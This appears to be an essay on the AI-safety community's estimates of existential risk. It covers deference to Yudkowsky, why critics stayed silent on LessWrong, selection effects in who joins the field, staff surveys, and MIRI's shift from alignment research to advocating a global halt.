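People deferred to Yudkowsky anyway, and on more than P(doom). In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), a researcher named Tsvi recalled being asked in 2016 why he studied decision theory, the study of how agents should make choices. He would explain, sincerely, how it might help with alignment. He later thought he should have given a simpler answer, because his main reason was that Yudkowsky worked on it, it seemed interesting and Tsvi knew mathematics. He thought many people had followed Yudkowsky like this, and that as a result the field had put too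 much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build AGI. He thought this deference had done harm even though he considered Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject.

Wei Dai, who had argued against several of Yudkowsky's strategic choices at the time, thought Yudkowsky was partly responsible for people deferring to him too much, because he wrote so confidently and didn't explicitly push back when they deferred. This only partly conflicts with Garfinkel's account. Yudkowsky did warn people to think for themselves, but he also told them that nearly everyone else in the field was avoiding the real problem, which left readers who trusted him with few other people to consult.

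Wei Dai also thought that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have studied these strategic questions before deferring on them. Tsvi replied that each would take at least a career to master and that he certainly couldn't have done it when he was starting out. Even so, he had told dozens of relative newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. A follow-up post, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, suggests picking one important question every month or year to start becoming an expert on, and deferring on the rest for now.

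### Choosing research and dividing money

That advice suits a newcomer who has already decided to work on alignment. Knowing whether doom is 50% or 95% likely won't help her choose between studying the insides of neural networks and looking for a mathematical description of an AI that accepts correction. She needs to know why Yudkowsky expects one method to fail and why Christiano disagrees. Shah and Ngo both thought deference should matter much less to researchers than to people making other decisions, and Ngo was most excited about people acting on strong worldviews of their own. She can treat Yudkowsky's reputation as a reason to read him early, then choose what to work on based on the arguments.

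The probability matters more if she is still choosing between AI and pandemics. But unless she adopts a figure close to certainty, it may matter less than how much better she would be at one job than the other. In the table, moving from no deference to 30% reduces the value of the pandemic work by less than a third. Another commenter under Garfinkel's post proposed a similar limit. They thought people could move towards Yudkowsky's estimate and conclude "we're probably doomed", without adopting "99% chance of doom".

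Funders can't set the doom estimates aside as easily as newcomers can, because they have to decide how much money each cause gets. But they can divide their money between worldviews, while a newcomer has only one career. Open Philanthropy considers several worldviews plausible and has described being drawn to grants that look outstanding under only some of them. Ngo expected that giving Yudkowsky's worldview a larger share would make little difference to alignment funding, because in 2022 the field didn't know how to use more money. He thought it would matter more for decisions about people.

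Shah answered that if organisers raise the weight they give Yudkowsky from 10% to 20%, they might introduce twice as many people to alignment through his ideas, or send twice as many to fellowships at MIRI. They might also recruit more people who are good at mathematics and fewer who know machine learning. He expected these introductions to strongly affect what people came to believe and work on. The organisers' deference can therefore influence a newcomer's view before she has read enough to decide whom to trust.

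## Why disagreement with the pessimists often stayed private

Newcomers can weigh only the opinions that people express, and some of Yudkowsky's critics kept theirs to themselves. One was a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research, who wrote down their disagreements with Yudkowsky's list of lethalities when it appeared but told nobody. In a comment on Christiano's June 2022 reply to the list, the student said they were happy to find that many of these disagreements matched his.

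The student compared the two sets of objections and found eleven in common. Three others were only in the private list. The first was that many of Yudkowsky's arguments assumed an AI that plans using exotic decision theory, which the student thought the earliest superintelligent systems were unlikely to do. The second, which also contradicted Christiano, was that companies might have to solve some alignment problems to make money, since nobody can use an AI-run power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. The third was that people can make progress on alignment without having discovered the problem for themselves, much as most of the DeepMind respondents later argued.

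Yudkowsky asked why people had kept their disagreement with him private ("Why privately?!"). He wondered whether they had worried about how others would react until Christiano voiced his own disagreement. He said this kind of silence was common in many fields, and that it explained why the tone of talk about AI safety had shifted so quickly once Yudkowsky himself was "first to say everybody's dead". If people who disagreed with him were now staying quiet for the same reason, he wanted them to start talking.

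### How one missing speaker can silence a group

Sociologists have a model of the process Yudkowsky described. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied decisions whose drawbacks and benefits depend on how many others make the same choice. His main example was a riot, where each person is less likely to be arrested as the crowd grows. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must join in before she does.

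Suppose ten people disagree with a famous researcher. The first will say so even if nobody else has. The second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. When the first person speaks, the second does too, then the third, until all ten have spoken.

Without the second person, the first still speaks, but the next most willing person is waiting for two others to speak and hears only one, so nobody else says anything. A reader would think only one person disagrees with the researcher, when nine do.

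If *r*(*t*) is the share of the group that has spoken by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the smaller group, one person in nine has spoken and only one in nine has a threshold of 1/9 or lower, so the process stops at once.

Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 and replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. Instead of all 100 people rioting, one person broke a window. He imagined newspapers blaming radicals for the first event and praising the "solid citizens" who watched the second, although the two crowds differed by only one person. He warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does.

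Real people don't follow their thresholds so exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in people's behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to a gap like this. Someone who usually waits for two others may occasionally speak after one and prompt the rest to speak. A forum with thousands of users is therefore unlikely to fall silent because one critic is missing. But a group can still stay quiet if each member will speak only after at least one other person has.

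### Hidden pessimism before 2022

On Yudkowsky's account, other people already thought that AI would probably kill everyone but didn't want to be the first to say so, and he was willing to say so first. His posts in April and June 2022 made it safer for them to speak, and the tone changed without anyone having to change their estimate.

A little evidence suggests that pessimists had felt this pressure. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an EA Forum post, remembered worrying that giving their real probabilities in an August 2020 survey of researchers would make them or the community look weird. They gave their real probabilities anyway, partly because they thought the survey was anonymous, but felt odd about answering 65% to some questions. In two conversations, they had also noticed themselves unintentionally giving unusually low chances of AI transforming the world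 within ten years.

That is one person's memory, and deference to Yudkowsky could have produced the same change in tone. The posts could also have contributed by attracting people who were already frightened. Anonymous surveys of the same people before and after 2022 could help distinguish these explanations, since their estimates would have stayed about the same if Yudkowsky only freed them to speak, but risen if they deferred to him.

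Soares had already given a written estimate of 77%, but it was in a technical review, and the title of Yudkowsky's April essay was much harder to miss.

### What critics were afraid of

The student answered Yudkowsky's question by listing reasons in order of importance. The main one was that turning private notes into a proper post would take a lot of effort. The second was a fear that people would dismiss an unknown writer as a "self-impressed newcomer", which mattered more to someone changing careers. The student had also expected somebody more established to write a better reply, and was anxious about posting in general.

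The student had also found the list unhelpful or worse, and hesitated to reply for fear of sounding too angry. The last reason, perhaps 1% of the hesitation, was that the student planned to teach a course on decision theory at Harvard and perhaps invite Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture.

Granovetter's model fits only some of these reasons. When a respected critic speaks first, some people join in, but others decide that they no longer need to. Christiano's reply made disagreement safer, but it also made another reply less necessary. The student suspected that other people who had been drafting rebuttals were now wondering whether to post them.

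Other participants put more of the blame on Yudkowsky. One told him that he had a "blind spot" about his position as a community leader. The commenter said that when he angrily dismissed other people's efforts, they stopped proposing plans because they didn't want to add what he called noise or have him think they were stupid. The commenter thought this applied to almost everyone except familiar figures such as Christiano.

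Someone else claimed that LessWrong users held people who disagreed with Yudkowsky to a much higher standard than people who agreed with him. In their view, a weak argument on his side could go unchallenged, while critics had to expect many users to tell them why they were wrong. They said the same was true for other famous users.

A third commenter, who wasn't a researcher, said they would never post their questions on LessWrong. They quoted Yudkowsky's reply to Yitz about how much he was missing, and expected a similar answer from Yudkowsky or somebody who had learned from him. They wrote that the site had become noticeably more hostile since the "dignity" essay, and they held Yudkowsky at least partly responsible.

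The list of lethalities also made some people reluctant to ask questions. Aryeh Englander had several and explained in his *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* (2022) why he hadn't asked them. He disliked conflict and didn't want Yudkowsky or anyone else to yell at him. He found Yudkowsky intimidating, didn't want to look uninformed, and felt that people expected more preparation than he had time for. He started the thread because he thought others probably felt the same.

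Yudkowsky was puzzled that someone could write a list of disagreements with him and then be too worried to publish it. He suspected that such people feared others' reactions as well as his. Several participants agreed but said he had set the example. One, citing a book on preventing disasters, said leaders often fail to get criticism just by asking for it. The book's advice was for leaders to admit their own mistakes and arrange regular conversations, so that junior people don't have to take the first step.

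When asked, at least one participant did reply with an objection, based on how people come to have values. This person said the list had made alignment look easier. They had already expected Yudkowsky to be very pessimistic, and were relieved that he hadn't found any new kind of obstacle.

The thread is good evidence that some critics kept quiet partly out of fear, but it doesn't show how common this was. The most reluctant people would not have commented, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to join the discussion. Nobody had compared how readers treated equally good arguments for and against Yudkowsky, so the claim that arguments against him were held to a higher standard is only an impression.

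### Reasons that had little to do with Yudkowsky

People keep most of their thoughts to themselves on any subject. One self-described lurker had written down plenty of ideas about alignment over the years but not published them. Someone who is still learning may want to record an idea and check it later, without cluttering the discussion or risking a lasting reputation as someone not worth listening to. The lurker thought such ordinary reasons mattered more than fear of disagreeing with high-status people, and that the LessWrong community was pretty good at showing that it valued high-quality criticism.

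The two explanations overlap, as the lurker recognized. A beginner decides whether she is ready to contribute partly by how good she thinks her ideas are, and Yudkowsky had just told beginners that nearly all work in the field was worthless. Even if she then stayed silent out of modesty rather than fear, he would have influenced her decision.

Some disagreements also take a long time to explain. Another participant disagreed with several points on the list but hadn't written a reply, because the objections depended on an unfamiliar theory of how minds acquire values. The conclusions alone would have meant little to readers who didn't know the theory, so this participant was writing posts about the theory first.

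Other researchers prefer to argue in private. In a later LessWrong discussion, one of them said that the only good medium for such disagreements was private conversation in person. He had studied one question for years and didn't expect a short exchange of comments to change his mind. Another disagreed, and recalled that in early 2022 he had taken two weeks to abandon a view of alignment he had built up over four years. But most of the arguments that persuaded him had come in comments on shared documents, which a newcomer reading the forum could not have seen either.

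Fear of commenters extended beyond beginners and Yudkowsky's critics. One EA Forum user had heard from several central members of the movement that they hated posting there and were scared of the response. One person in the 2022 thread even found Yudkowsky's bluntness reassuring, and would have gone to him first for an opinion on their own plans because he so obviously wasn't trying to look impressive or professional.

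### Whether LessWrong punished disagreement

LessWrong readers rewarded Christiano's reply with 898 points, compared with 929 for the list it criticized. When users later voted on the best of the 5,330 posts published in 2022, *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* ranked the list first, the "dignity" essay second and Christiano's reply third. A post of counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk came 18th. These results suggest that readers were not generally hostile to criticism, but Christiano was already one of the best-known researchers in the field, so they are much weaker evidence of how readers would have treated the student.

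*Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'* (Lawsen, 2022), published that August, is a closer comparison. Lawsen told readers that he wasn't an alignment researcher, and tried to record what he thought before adjusting for the views of the field. He hoped to encourage others to do the same. His post received 27 points and no comments, which makes it easier to understand why the student thought a full post wasn't worth the effort.

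Users were still divided about LessWrong's culture in late 2023. In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, a request for feedback, one person said they dreaded logging on and complained of groupthink. They were nervous about posting this in case they lost goodwill with the moderators. But they also thought the groupthink had eased over the last year or two, whereas the critic in Christiano's thread had seen the opposite. A long-standing writer said they now received fewer comments that built on strange ideas and more that discouraged them, and thought this happened to every community as it aged. Others called LessWrong the best place for discussion on the internet and praised its civility. People chose whether to answer, so we can't tell from the replies which experience was more common.

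Turner, who had criticized the pessimists openly, eventually moved his writing to his own website. In *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home* (2024), he wrote that LessWrong and parts of the community around it didn't meet his standards for "discourse, truth-seeking, charity, and community health". He left the details for another time and didn't blame the pessimists. He planned to keep copying his posts to LessWrong but mostly not to read or answer the comments, so newcomers there would see fewer arguments between him and the people he disagreed with.

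### How silence changes what a newcomer sees

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Of 100 people who follow the debate, 40 think doom is nearly certain and 60 think it is much less likely. In each group, half post their opinion if they feel comfortable, but only a tenth do if they are worried about the reaction.

| Who feels uncomfortable | Pessimists who post | Others who post | Pessimists' share of published opinion |
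|---|---|---|---|
| The pessimists | 4 | 30 | 12% |
| Nobody | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| The others | 20 | 6 | 77% |

If the discomfort moves from the pessimists to everyone else, the pessimists' share of published opinion rises from 12% to 77%, although nobody has changed their mind. A student arriving after the change would mistake a minority view for the consensus. She might raise her own estimate to match it. If she didn't, she would have a new reason to keep her doubts private, and the next student would see even less disagreement.

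Alignment researchers have misjudged what their colleagues think. AE Studio, a company that works on alignment, asked about 125 of them in 2024 for their own views and what they thought the community believed. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they were significantly more hopeful about making real progress on alignment before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. Most didn't expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly predicted that other researchers did. About 60% had been in the field for less than two years, so many of those who made these mistakes were newcomers.

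The researchers may have misjudged each other because hopeful ones said less in public than gloomy ones, but the survey doesn't show the cause. People in the EA movement misjudged each other too, on matters that had nothing to do with doom. For instance, they overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their community valued high intelligence. The alignment researchers also doubted that current work was on track to solve the problem, so being more hopeful than expected didn't mean they thought the danger was small. Some complained in written answers that a few thought leaders had too much influence, but AE Studio summarized those answers with a language model and didn't report how many people made this complaint.

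Uncertainty about what the field believes has led other people to run polls. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* polled 15 alignment researchers and then forum users, because people had expressed very different ideas of where the community stood. A poll lets people give their view without writing or defending a post, and if it is anonymous, nobody has to be the first to disagree in public. The commenter who had cited the book on disasters noted that it advised against anonymous surveys, since they imply that speaking openly is unsafe. The commenter thought the EA community should use them anyway, because in their experience speaking openly there often was unsafe.

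## Who joins and who stays

People who expect AI to kill everyone have more reason than others to work on AI safety, so a poll of people in the field can overrepresent that view even if everyone answers honestly.

Suppose 1,000 people read about AI risk. Afterwards, 100 put the chance of doom at 80% and the other 900 put it at 10%. Half of the first group join the field, but only 5% of the second do. In each of the next three years, 10% of the pessimists in the field and 30% of the others leave.

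| Group | People at 80% | People at 10% | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readers | 100 | 900 | 17% | 10% |
| Those who join | 50 | 45 | 47% | 80% |
| Those still there after three years | 36 | 15 | 59% | 80% |

In the example, a student who asks around after three years will meet more than twice as many people who put the chance of doom at 80% as people who put it at 10%. Readers at 10% originally outnumbered those at 80% nine to one, and nobody has changed their mind.

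The result depends on the ratio between the two joining rates. Pessimists start out outnumbered 9 to 1 but are ten times as likely to join, so among the joiners they outnumber the others 10 to 9. If they were only twice as likely to join, they would make up about 18% of the joiners and the mean estimate would be 23%. Selection therefore has to be strong to turn a small minority into a majority. Deference can raise the mean further. If the 45 calmer joiners each move a third of the way towards their colleagues' average, the mean rises from 47% to 53%.

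Employers may also become warier of people who worry less about AI. In *Chris_Leong’s Shortform*, Leong objected after three people left one organisation for work he thought would speed up AI. He believed that groups which forecast or test AI need staff with varied views to counter bias. But he argued that if less worried staff use what they learn there to profit from the AI boom, colleagues can't share information freely and funders have less reason to support the group. An employer who responds by hiring only very worried people will raise the staff's average estimate of AI risk, whatever the real danger is.

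### The survey at Conjecture

Conjecture, the alignment company that Connor Leahy ran, shows how hard it is to tell selection from persuasion. *Conjecture internal survey* (Sala, 2023) polled the company's staff in April 2023 and received 23 responses. One question asked for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The other asked for the chance that AI would cause this for any reason, including deliberate misuse.

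| Cause of the catastrophe | Median | Mean | Most common range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 70% | 59% | 60% to 80% |
| Any AI cause | 80% | 71% | Above 80% |

Nobody answered below 10% on either question, and most people answered above 60% on both. The means are lower than the medians because a minority gave much lower figures.

The respondents' main complaint was that neither question had a time limit. Sala suspected that they were thinking roughly of this century. They also took account of safety work by Conjecture and others, and Sala expected their answers to be higher without it. Eighteen people estimated when AGI would arrive, and most chose 2030 or 2035. Sala had borrowed that question from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose forecast at the time was 2031 and probably influenced them.

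One reader was glad that Conjecture had made its views easy for outsiders to see. Another replied that the results would look much the same whether or not doom was likely. The second reader recalled that Leahy's own estimate was around 90%, and that he had founded Conjecture to work on alignment in a world where AGI comes very soon. Such a company attracts people who think as he does, though they will probably be a little less extreme. The reader thought similar figures from Facebook's AI staff would be much stronger evidence, since few people join Facebook out of a belief that AI will kill everyone.

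A newcomer should therefore hardly change her estimate because of the survey. But the reply shows only that hiring could have produced the results, and Leahy may also have persuaded people after they arrived. To find out, Conjecture would have had to ask applicants for their estimates and then ask the same people again a year later, including those who turned down a job or had left. The invented medians below show how the answers could separate the explanations:

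| New staff when they applied | The same people a year later | Similar applicants who worked elsewhere, a year later | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | Hiring |
| 30% | 70% | 30% | Persuasion at the company |
| 30% | 70% | 70% | News or arguments that reached both groups |

Even the middle pattern would not show whether the new staff had followed the arguments or deferred to their colleagues. Conjecture could have investigated this by also asking the new staff for their independent impressions.

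Eleven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) estimated the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, provided no other catastrophe comes first. Their combined forecast was 25%. To reduce worries about bias, Eli Lifland, who combined the answers, made a separate calculation for the five members who had not been highly engaged in EA before they joined the group, and got 14%, or about half the odds. The difference is equally consistent with EA attracting worried people and with EA making people worried. It could also easily be chance, since the subgroup had only five people and individual answers across the group ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

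### Sempere's case against very high estimates

Nuño Sempere, another member of Samotsvety, thought that selection affects arguments as well as people. In January 2023 he explained that he distrusted estimates such as 80% by 2070 because a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments that AGI is dangerous, and no community had put the same effort into arguments against. A fellow forecaster pointed out that somebody who hears the case and thinks the risk is below one in a million will probably do something else. That person's first objections may be weak, but they might be much better after years of work.

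The forecaster compared this to Christian apologetics. More people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so a fair-minded reader may find the defenders more convincing in print whether or not they are right. The forecaster added that having this advantage doesn't make a side wrong, since defenders of evolution had built up a similar stock of replies to creationists.

Sempere had heard enthusiasts say that they have to persuade newcomers one at a time because each has a different reason for rejecting their theory of doom. He thought this method could produce converts even if the evidence as a whole was against doom. A reader gave a hypothetical example with 50 pieces of evidence for doom and 100 against, in which each newcomer knows only 20 of the 100. An advocate who knows all 50 would win every conversation, and nobody would add up the different newcomers' objections.

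Sempere was also suspicious of the San Francisco Bay Area, where many people in AI safety live. He had noticed people often raise their estimates after moving there. He suspected that leaders of the movement there treated short timelines and high risk as the rational view, which would give newcomers a strong social incentive to agree. He thought that people cut off from their normal surroundings become more open to strange ideas, true or false. He had taken part in ESPR, a summer camp on reasoning for young people, and was disturbed by how much it had this effect. An instructor told him that the camp had since separated from its former organiser, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and was trying to correct the problem. A MIRI staff member who had attended two CFAR workshops for adults said that neither had seemed dishonest.

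The effect of moving to the Bay Area for AI safety is hard to interpret because people who go have often already decided that the risk is serious, and once there they both learn from well-informed researchers and face social pressure. If pressure is the main cause, their estimates should tend to fall again after they leave.

Sempere's remaining worry was long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts. Many of the arguments he had absorbed were about hypothetical programs quite unlike today's neural networks, such as a far more powerful version of Eurisko, an early AI program that could revise its own rules. He wasn't sure which of the old concerns still applied. He agreed that an arbitrarily intelligent AI would be very dangerous, but thought he could infer little from this about near-future systems, where the same dangers might first appear in a milder form.

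He drew a comparison with Georgism, the proposal to raise all government revenue from a tax on the value of land. The amount of land is fixed, so the tax seems not to distort anyone's decisions, and this argument has persuaded many people. But somebody has to measure what the land is worth, and errors in that measurement could bring the distortions back. An argument whose steps all look sound can still reach a wrong conclusion because one of its concepts doesn't quite fit the world.

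Sempere suggested that forecasters estimate separately whether a model's concepts are good enough to support its conclusion. If a chain of reasoning gives a 90% chance of doom, a forecaster might think it equally likely that its concepts are sound or unsound, and put the chance of doom at 10% if they are unsound:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

To reach 80% overall, she would have to be about 88% sure of the concepts. Sempere gave a 40% chance that people could build advanced power-seeking AI at a reasonable cost by 2070, and put the chance of doom at around 10%. He admitted that he was largely arguing with views he had met around MIRI, CFAR and LessWrong between 2016 and 2019, and that perhaps nobody still held them.

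### Grace's suspicion and Lifland's hesitations

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) suspected that when people think about AI risk, "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense", a habit that could push estimates towards certainty. For example, people treat a regulation as worthless if it wouldn't stop every dangerous project. Grace offered this to explain why people had neglected ways to slow AI down, and called it a weak guess and very possibly unfair. But one reader of Sempere's post gave the same habit as a main reason for doubting arguments for doom.

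Such a habit could greatly change an estimate. If a disaster requires five things to happen, each 90% likely given the ones before, its probability is 59%. Someone who treats each of the five as certain will estimate 100%, which is the reverse of Soares's multi-stage fallacy.

In *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk*, Lifland (2022) examined whether he had good reasons for hesitating to accept high estimates, having been interested in AI risk for some time. He dismissed several reasons because they reflected his own personality and wishes. He enjoyed being a contrarian, and he found Yudkowsky bombastic. He wanted children, and found it hard to accept that AI might be the most likely reason for them to die young. He had also distrusted AI experts because the importance of AI was too convenient a conclusion for them, and everyone else because they didn't know enough,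 so he had an excuse to ignore anyone's view.

He took other reasons more seriously. MIRI's 2021 conversations had shown how deeply researchers disagreed about where AI was going, and many smart people outside the field weren't worried. Yudkowsky had been overconfident about technology before. The story also resembles a religious prophecy that something will soon arrive and bring either paradise or death. Lifland gave that resemblance little weight, since successful start-ups share some features with cults too.

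He stayed despite his hesitations. He still considered AI the biggest existential risk by a substantial margin, and in 2022 he put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 35%. He later became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which he discussed in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026).

One item on Lifland's list, that he likes being proved right, could keep people away from pessimism. Someone who predicts extinction will be embarrassed if it doesn't happen, but nobody will be left to acknowledge the prediction if it does.

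### Selection in the other direction

Sempere's argument also casts doubt on low estimates. If people who find the risk implausible never study it, their confidence that AI is safe doesn't come from examining the case. Lifland quoted a partial answer from Philip Trammell's essay *But have they engaged with the arguments*. Trammell thought that experts can learn something when so many people don't consider an argument worth their time. A commenter in the essay's LessWrong discussion said that the critics he had in mind did engage with the arguments, but so badly that he trusted them less. Another commenter pointed out that a rude leader might seem to win debates because critics stop reading him.

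The MIRI staff member who defended CFAR thought the most important selection effect lowered estimates of AI risk, because machine learning is a much bigger field than AI safety, outsiders treat its researchers as the experts, and those researchers have reasons to say their work isn't dangerous. The staff member also thought that after decades of debate, anyone could find the main arguments on both sides with a little more searching. Sempere replied that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" was paying anyone to answer MIRI. Both could be right, since a researcher who would rather not discuss the danger may reassure outsiders without writing the careful rebuttal Sempere wanted.

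Public lists of estimates can leave out pessimists too. Scott Alexander, a blogger well known to LessWrong readers, compiled one in an essay that the SSC Podcast (2023) carried. The list made Yudkowsky look like the only person above 50%. Alexander warned that this wasn't true and explained that he couldn't think of other famous pessimists who had published a number.

Selection doesn't explain how the founders came to their view. MIRI began as an attempt to build AGI, and its first big donor, Peter Thiel, backed it because he saw its members as optimists about technology. According to the staff member, Thiel stopped backing it within a few years because they had become too gloomy. Yudkowsky had grown afraid of AI even though his friends and funders favoured rapid progress.

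Others started out as sceptics. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini recalls attending an OpenAI dinner in 2019 as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution about its language model GPT-2 was unreasonable. The model did no harm, but he later decided he had been right for the wrong reasons.

Even strong selection doesn't show that an estimate is false. A woman who became a seismologist because she was afraid of earthquakes may be right about where the next one will strike. Similarly, the 50 joiners in the example who hold the 80% estimate could be the readers who understood the arguments best. A newcomer can learn very little from how many of them there are, because people like them would have joined whether or not the estimate was right. But selection doesn't make their reasons any better or worse.

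Researchers can reduce the problem by recruiting doubters to study the subject. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 11 sceptics, nine of them forecasters with outstanding records, and 11 people worried about AI. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and debated each other. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Eighty hours is much more than most doubters spend on the question, though far less than the years of work Sempere had in mind.

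## Why MIRI moved from research to public advocacy

In 2017 MIRI's leaders still hoped their own research would help someone build a safe AGI. By 2024 their main aim was a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI, and they were trying to persuade governments and the public to support it.

### The research programme that failed

In December 2017, MIRI announced that it would explore new lines of research alongside its mathematical work (MIRI 2017). It hoped to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. MIRI had planned its strategy by working backwards from a good future. It believed people would need a long, stable period to decide what they wanted that future to be, and that somebody would first have to end the danger from AGI, most likely by building a limited AGI that could safely do a few tasks in science and engineering. Its builders would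 have to understand in detail how it solved problems, so MIRI looked for theories that would make such systems easier to understand.

Two years later, MIRI had added eight research staff (MIRI, 2019). Its yearly spending rose from about $1.9 million in 2017 to a peak of $7.7 million in 2020.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the work he had found most exciting had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. They had been looking for a new basis for AI that people could align, one that didn't rely on the gradient descent used to train today's neural networks. Soares didn't know whether the team had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong, but he thought progress was too slow given how soon AGI might arrive.

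This failure was a good reason for Soares and Yudkowsky to become more pessimistic, because they already doubted most of the field's other proposals and had now lost one of the few approaches they believed in. A reader who thinks that researchers can align neural networks has much less reason to raise her P(doom), because MIRI had been trying to do without neural networks. She also can't judge how good the attempt was, since MIRI kept most of the work private.

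Some of the researchers left, while others tried to rescue the project or moved to different experiments. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for a better plan, supported some smaller research projects and published its debates with other researchers. A MIRI employee wrote on LessWrong in 2022 that Soares and Yudkowsky were discouraged and knew of no new direction promising enough to work on themselves. The employee still thought that trying to solve alignment was the most useful thing the world could do, and wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches. A newcomer who trusted MIRI that year could therefore conclude that she should become a researcher.

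MIRI said little to the wider public. Many of its staff had long believed that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite developers and make them go faster.

### The article in *TIME*

Yudkowsky took his case to the public in early 2023, first on the Bankless podcast and then in *TIME* magazine. His *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), was a reply to a recent open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He wrote that making superintelligence safe could easily take at least 30 years, and that everyone would die if developers went ahead.

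He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big computer clusters, limit how much computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the limit as training methods improved. They would also track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted member governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

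The article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*. EA Forum users argued about whether it would frighten off ordinary readers, and one of them sent it to four friends who had no connection with EA or AI. The first friend couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took the danger seriously because experts did, and wanted to slow AI development drastically. The second found the article overwrought and noticed gaps in the argument, but also wanted more caution, reasoning from the article and common sense that it was plainly dangerous to develop something so powerful so quickly without understanding it.

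Yudkowsky lost some support over the sentence about airstrikes. Gretta Duleba, who had helped edit the article and later became MIRI's communications manager, called the wording a mistake because nobody involved had foreseen how people would take it. On LessWrong, one reader said the article first made them worry about Yudkowsky's judgement. This reader accused him of calling for nuclear strikes on AI centres, then reread the text and withdrew that claim. But they still thought he was overconfident, had made misleading statements that the public couldn't recognise as misleading, and couldn't discuss AI risk without polarising people.

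### New leaders and a new strategy

MIRI (2023) announced new leadership in October. Malo Bourgon, who had long handled much of its daily business, became chief executive. Soares moved from executive director to president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board, which MIRI said reflected the influence his views already had. Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he hadn't seen many hopeful paths. He thought the new public interest in AI had opened political possibilities that Bourgon was better placed to use.

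Bourgon set out the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. In a poll the previous autumn, most of its researchers expected AGI within ten years, with a median estimate of nine. MIRI therefore believed governments had to agree to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI until people understood it much better. It still planned to fund some alignment research, but expected to give policy and communications a higher priority.

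MIRI had put more hope in a technical solution because it thought such an agreement would be even harder to reach. It changed its mind for two reasons. It had lost more of its hope in research, partly because GPT-4 and its predecessor were more capable than some of the staff had expected. The public and policymakers had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. For example, Senator Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum in 2023 by asking everyone for their P(doom). MIRI still thought political efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but it had even less hope in every other plan that it knew of.

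### Which parts of the plan need near-certainty

Someone who puts the chance of doom at 20% can accept much of this. A 20% chance that everyone dies is reason enough to warn governments and the public. It also justifies what MIRI calls an "off switch", the laws, monitoring and technical controls that would let governments stop dangerous AI development if they later decided to. MIRI's *Summary* of its policy research points out that these controls would also reduce other risks, such as terrorism.

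Moving people out of alignment research is harder to justify for someone who puts the chance of doom at 20%. Their optimism may depend on researchers solving the remaining problems, so they would want more advocacy without less research. MIRI's choice depends on its belief that the research will almost certainly come too late.

The case for risking war depends most on a high P(doom). A commenter on the EA Forum thought Yudkowsky's plan made sense for someone above 99% but was "absolutely insane" for someone below 20%. Suppose a halt would halve the chance of doom, *p*, but enforcing it would add a chance *r* of a war as bad as extinction. The total risk with a halt is then *r* + (1 − *r*) × *p*/2, which is lower than *p* as long as *r* is less than *p*/(2 − *p*).

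| P(doom) without a halt | P(doom) with a halt and no war | Highest added risk of war worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 99% | 49.5% | 98% |

At a 20% chance of doom, the halt is worth it if it adds a 2% risk of war, but not if it adds 15%. At 99%, almost any risk of war is worth taking, so there is little need to estimate it. The calculation probably exaggerates the harm of a nuclear war, since some people would survive one, but it also leaves out the benefits people would lose by delaying AI.

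Commenters disagreed about how likely war would be. One pointed out that Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007 without starting a war. Another answered that neither country had nuclear weapons. Several defenders thought Yudkowsky was only describing how governments would enforce any serious treaty, with diplomacy and sanctions coming first.

Another commenter thought that a person who was 99% sure of doom showed integrity by asking for drastic action. David Mathers replied that people who know their estimate is far from most experts' should be cautious about acting on it, even after lowering it to allow for the disagreement. Otherwise the most extreme person in a group will act when nearly everyone else thinks it would do harm. He added that recommending something to governments is much less dangerous than doing it yourself, because governments also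 hear from other experts.

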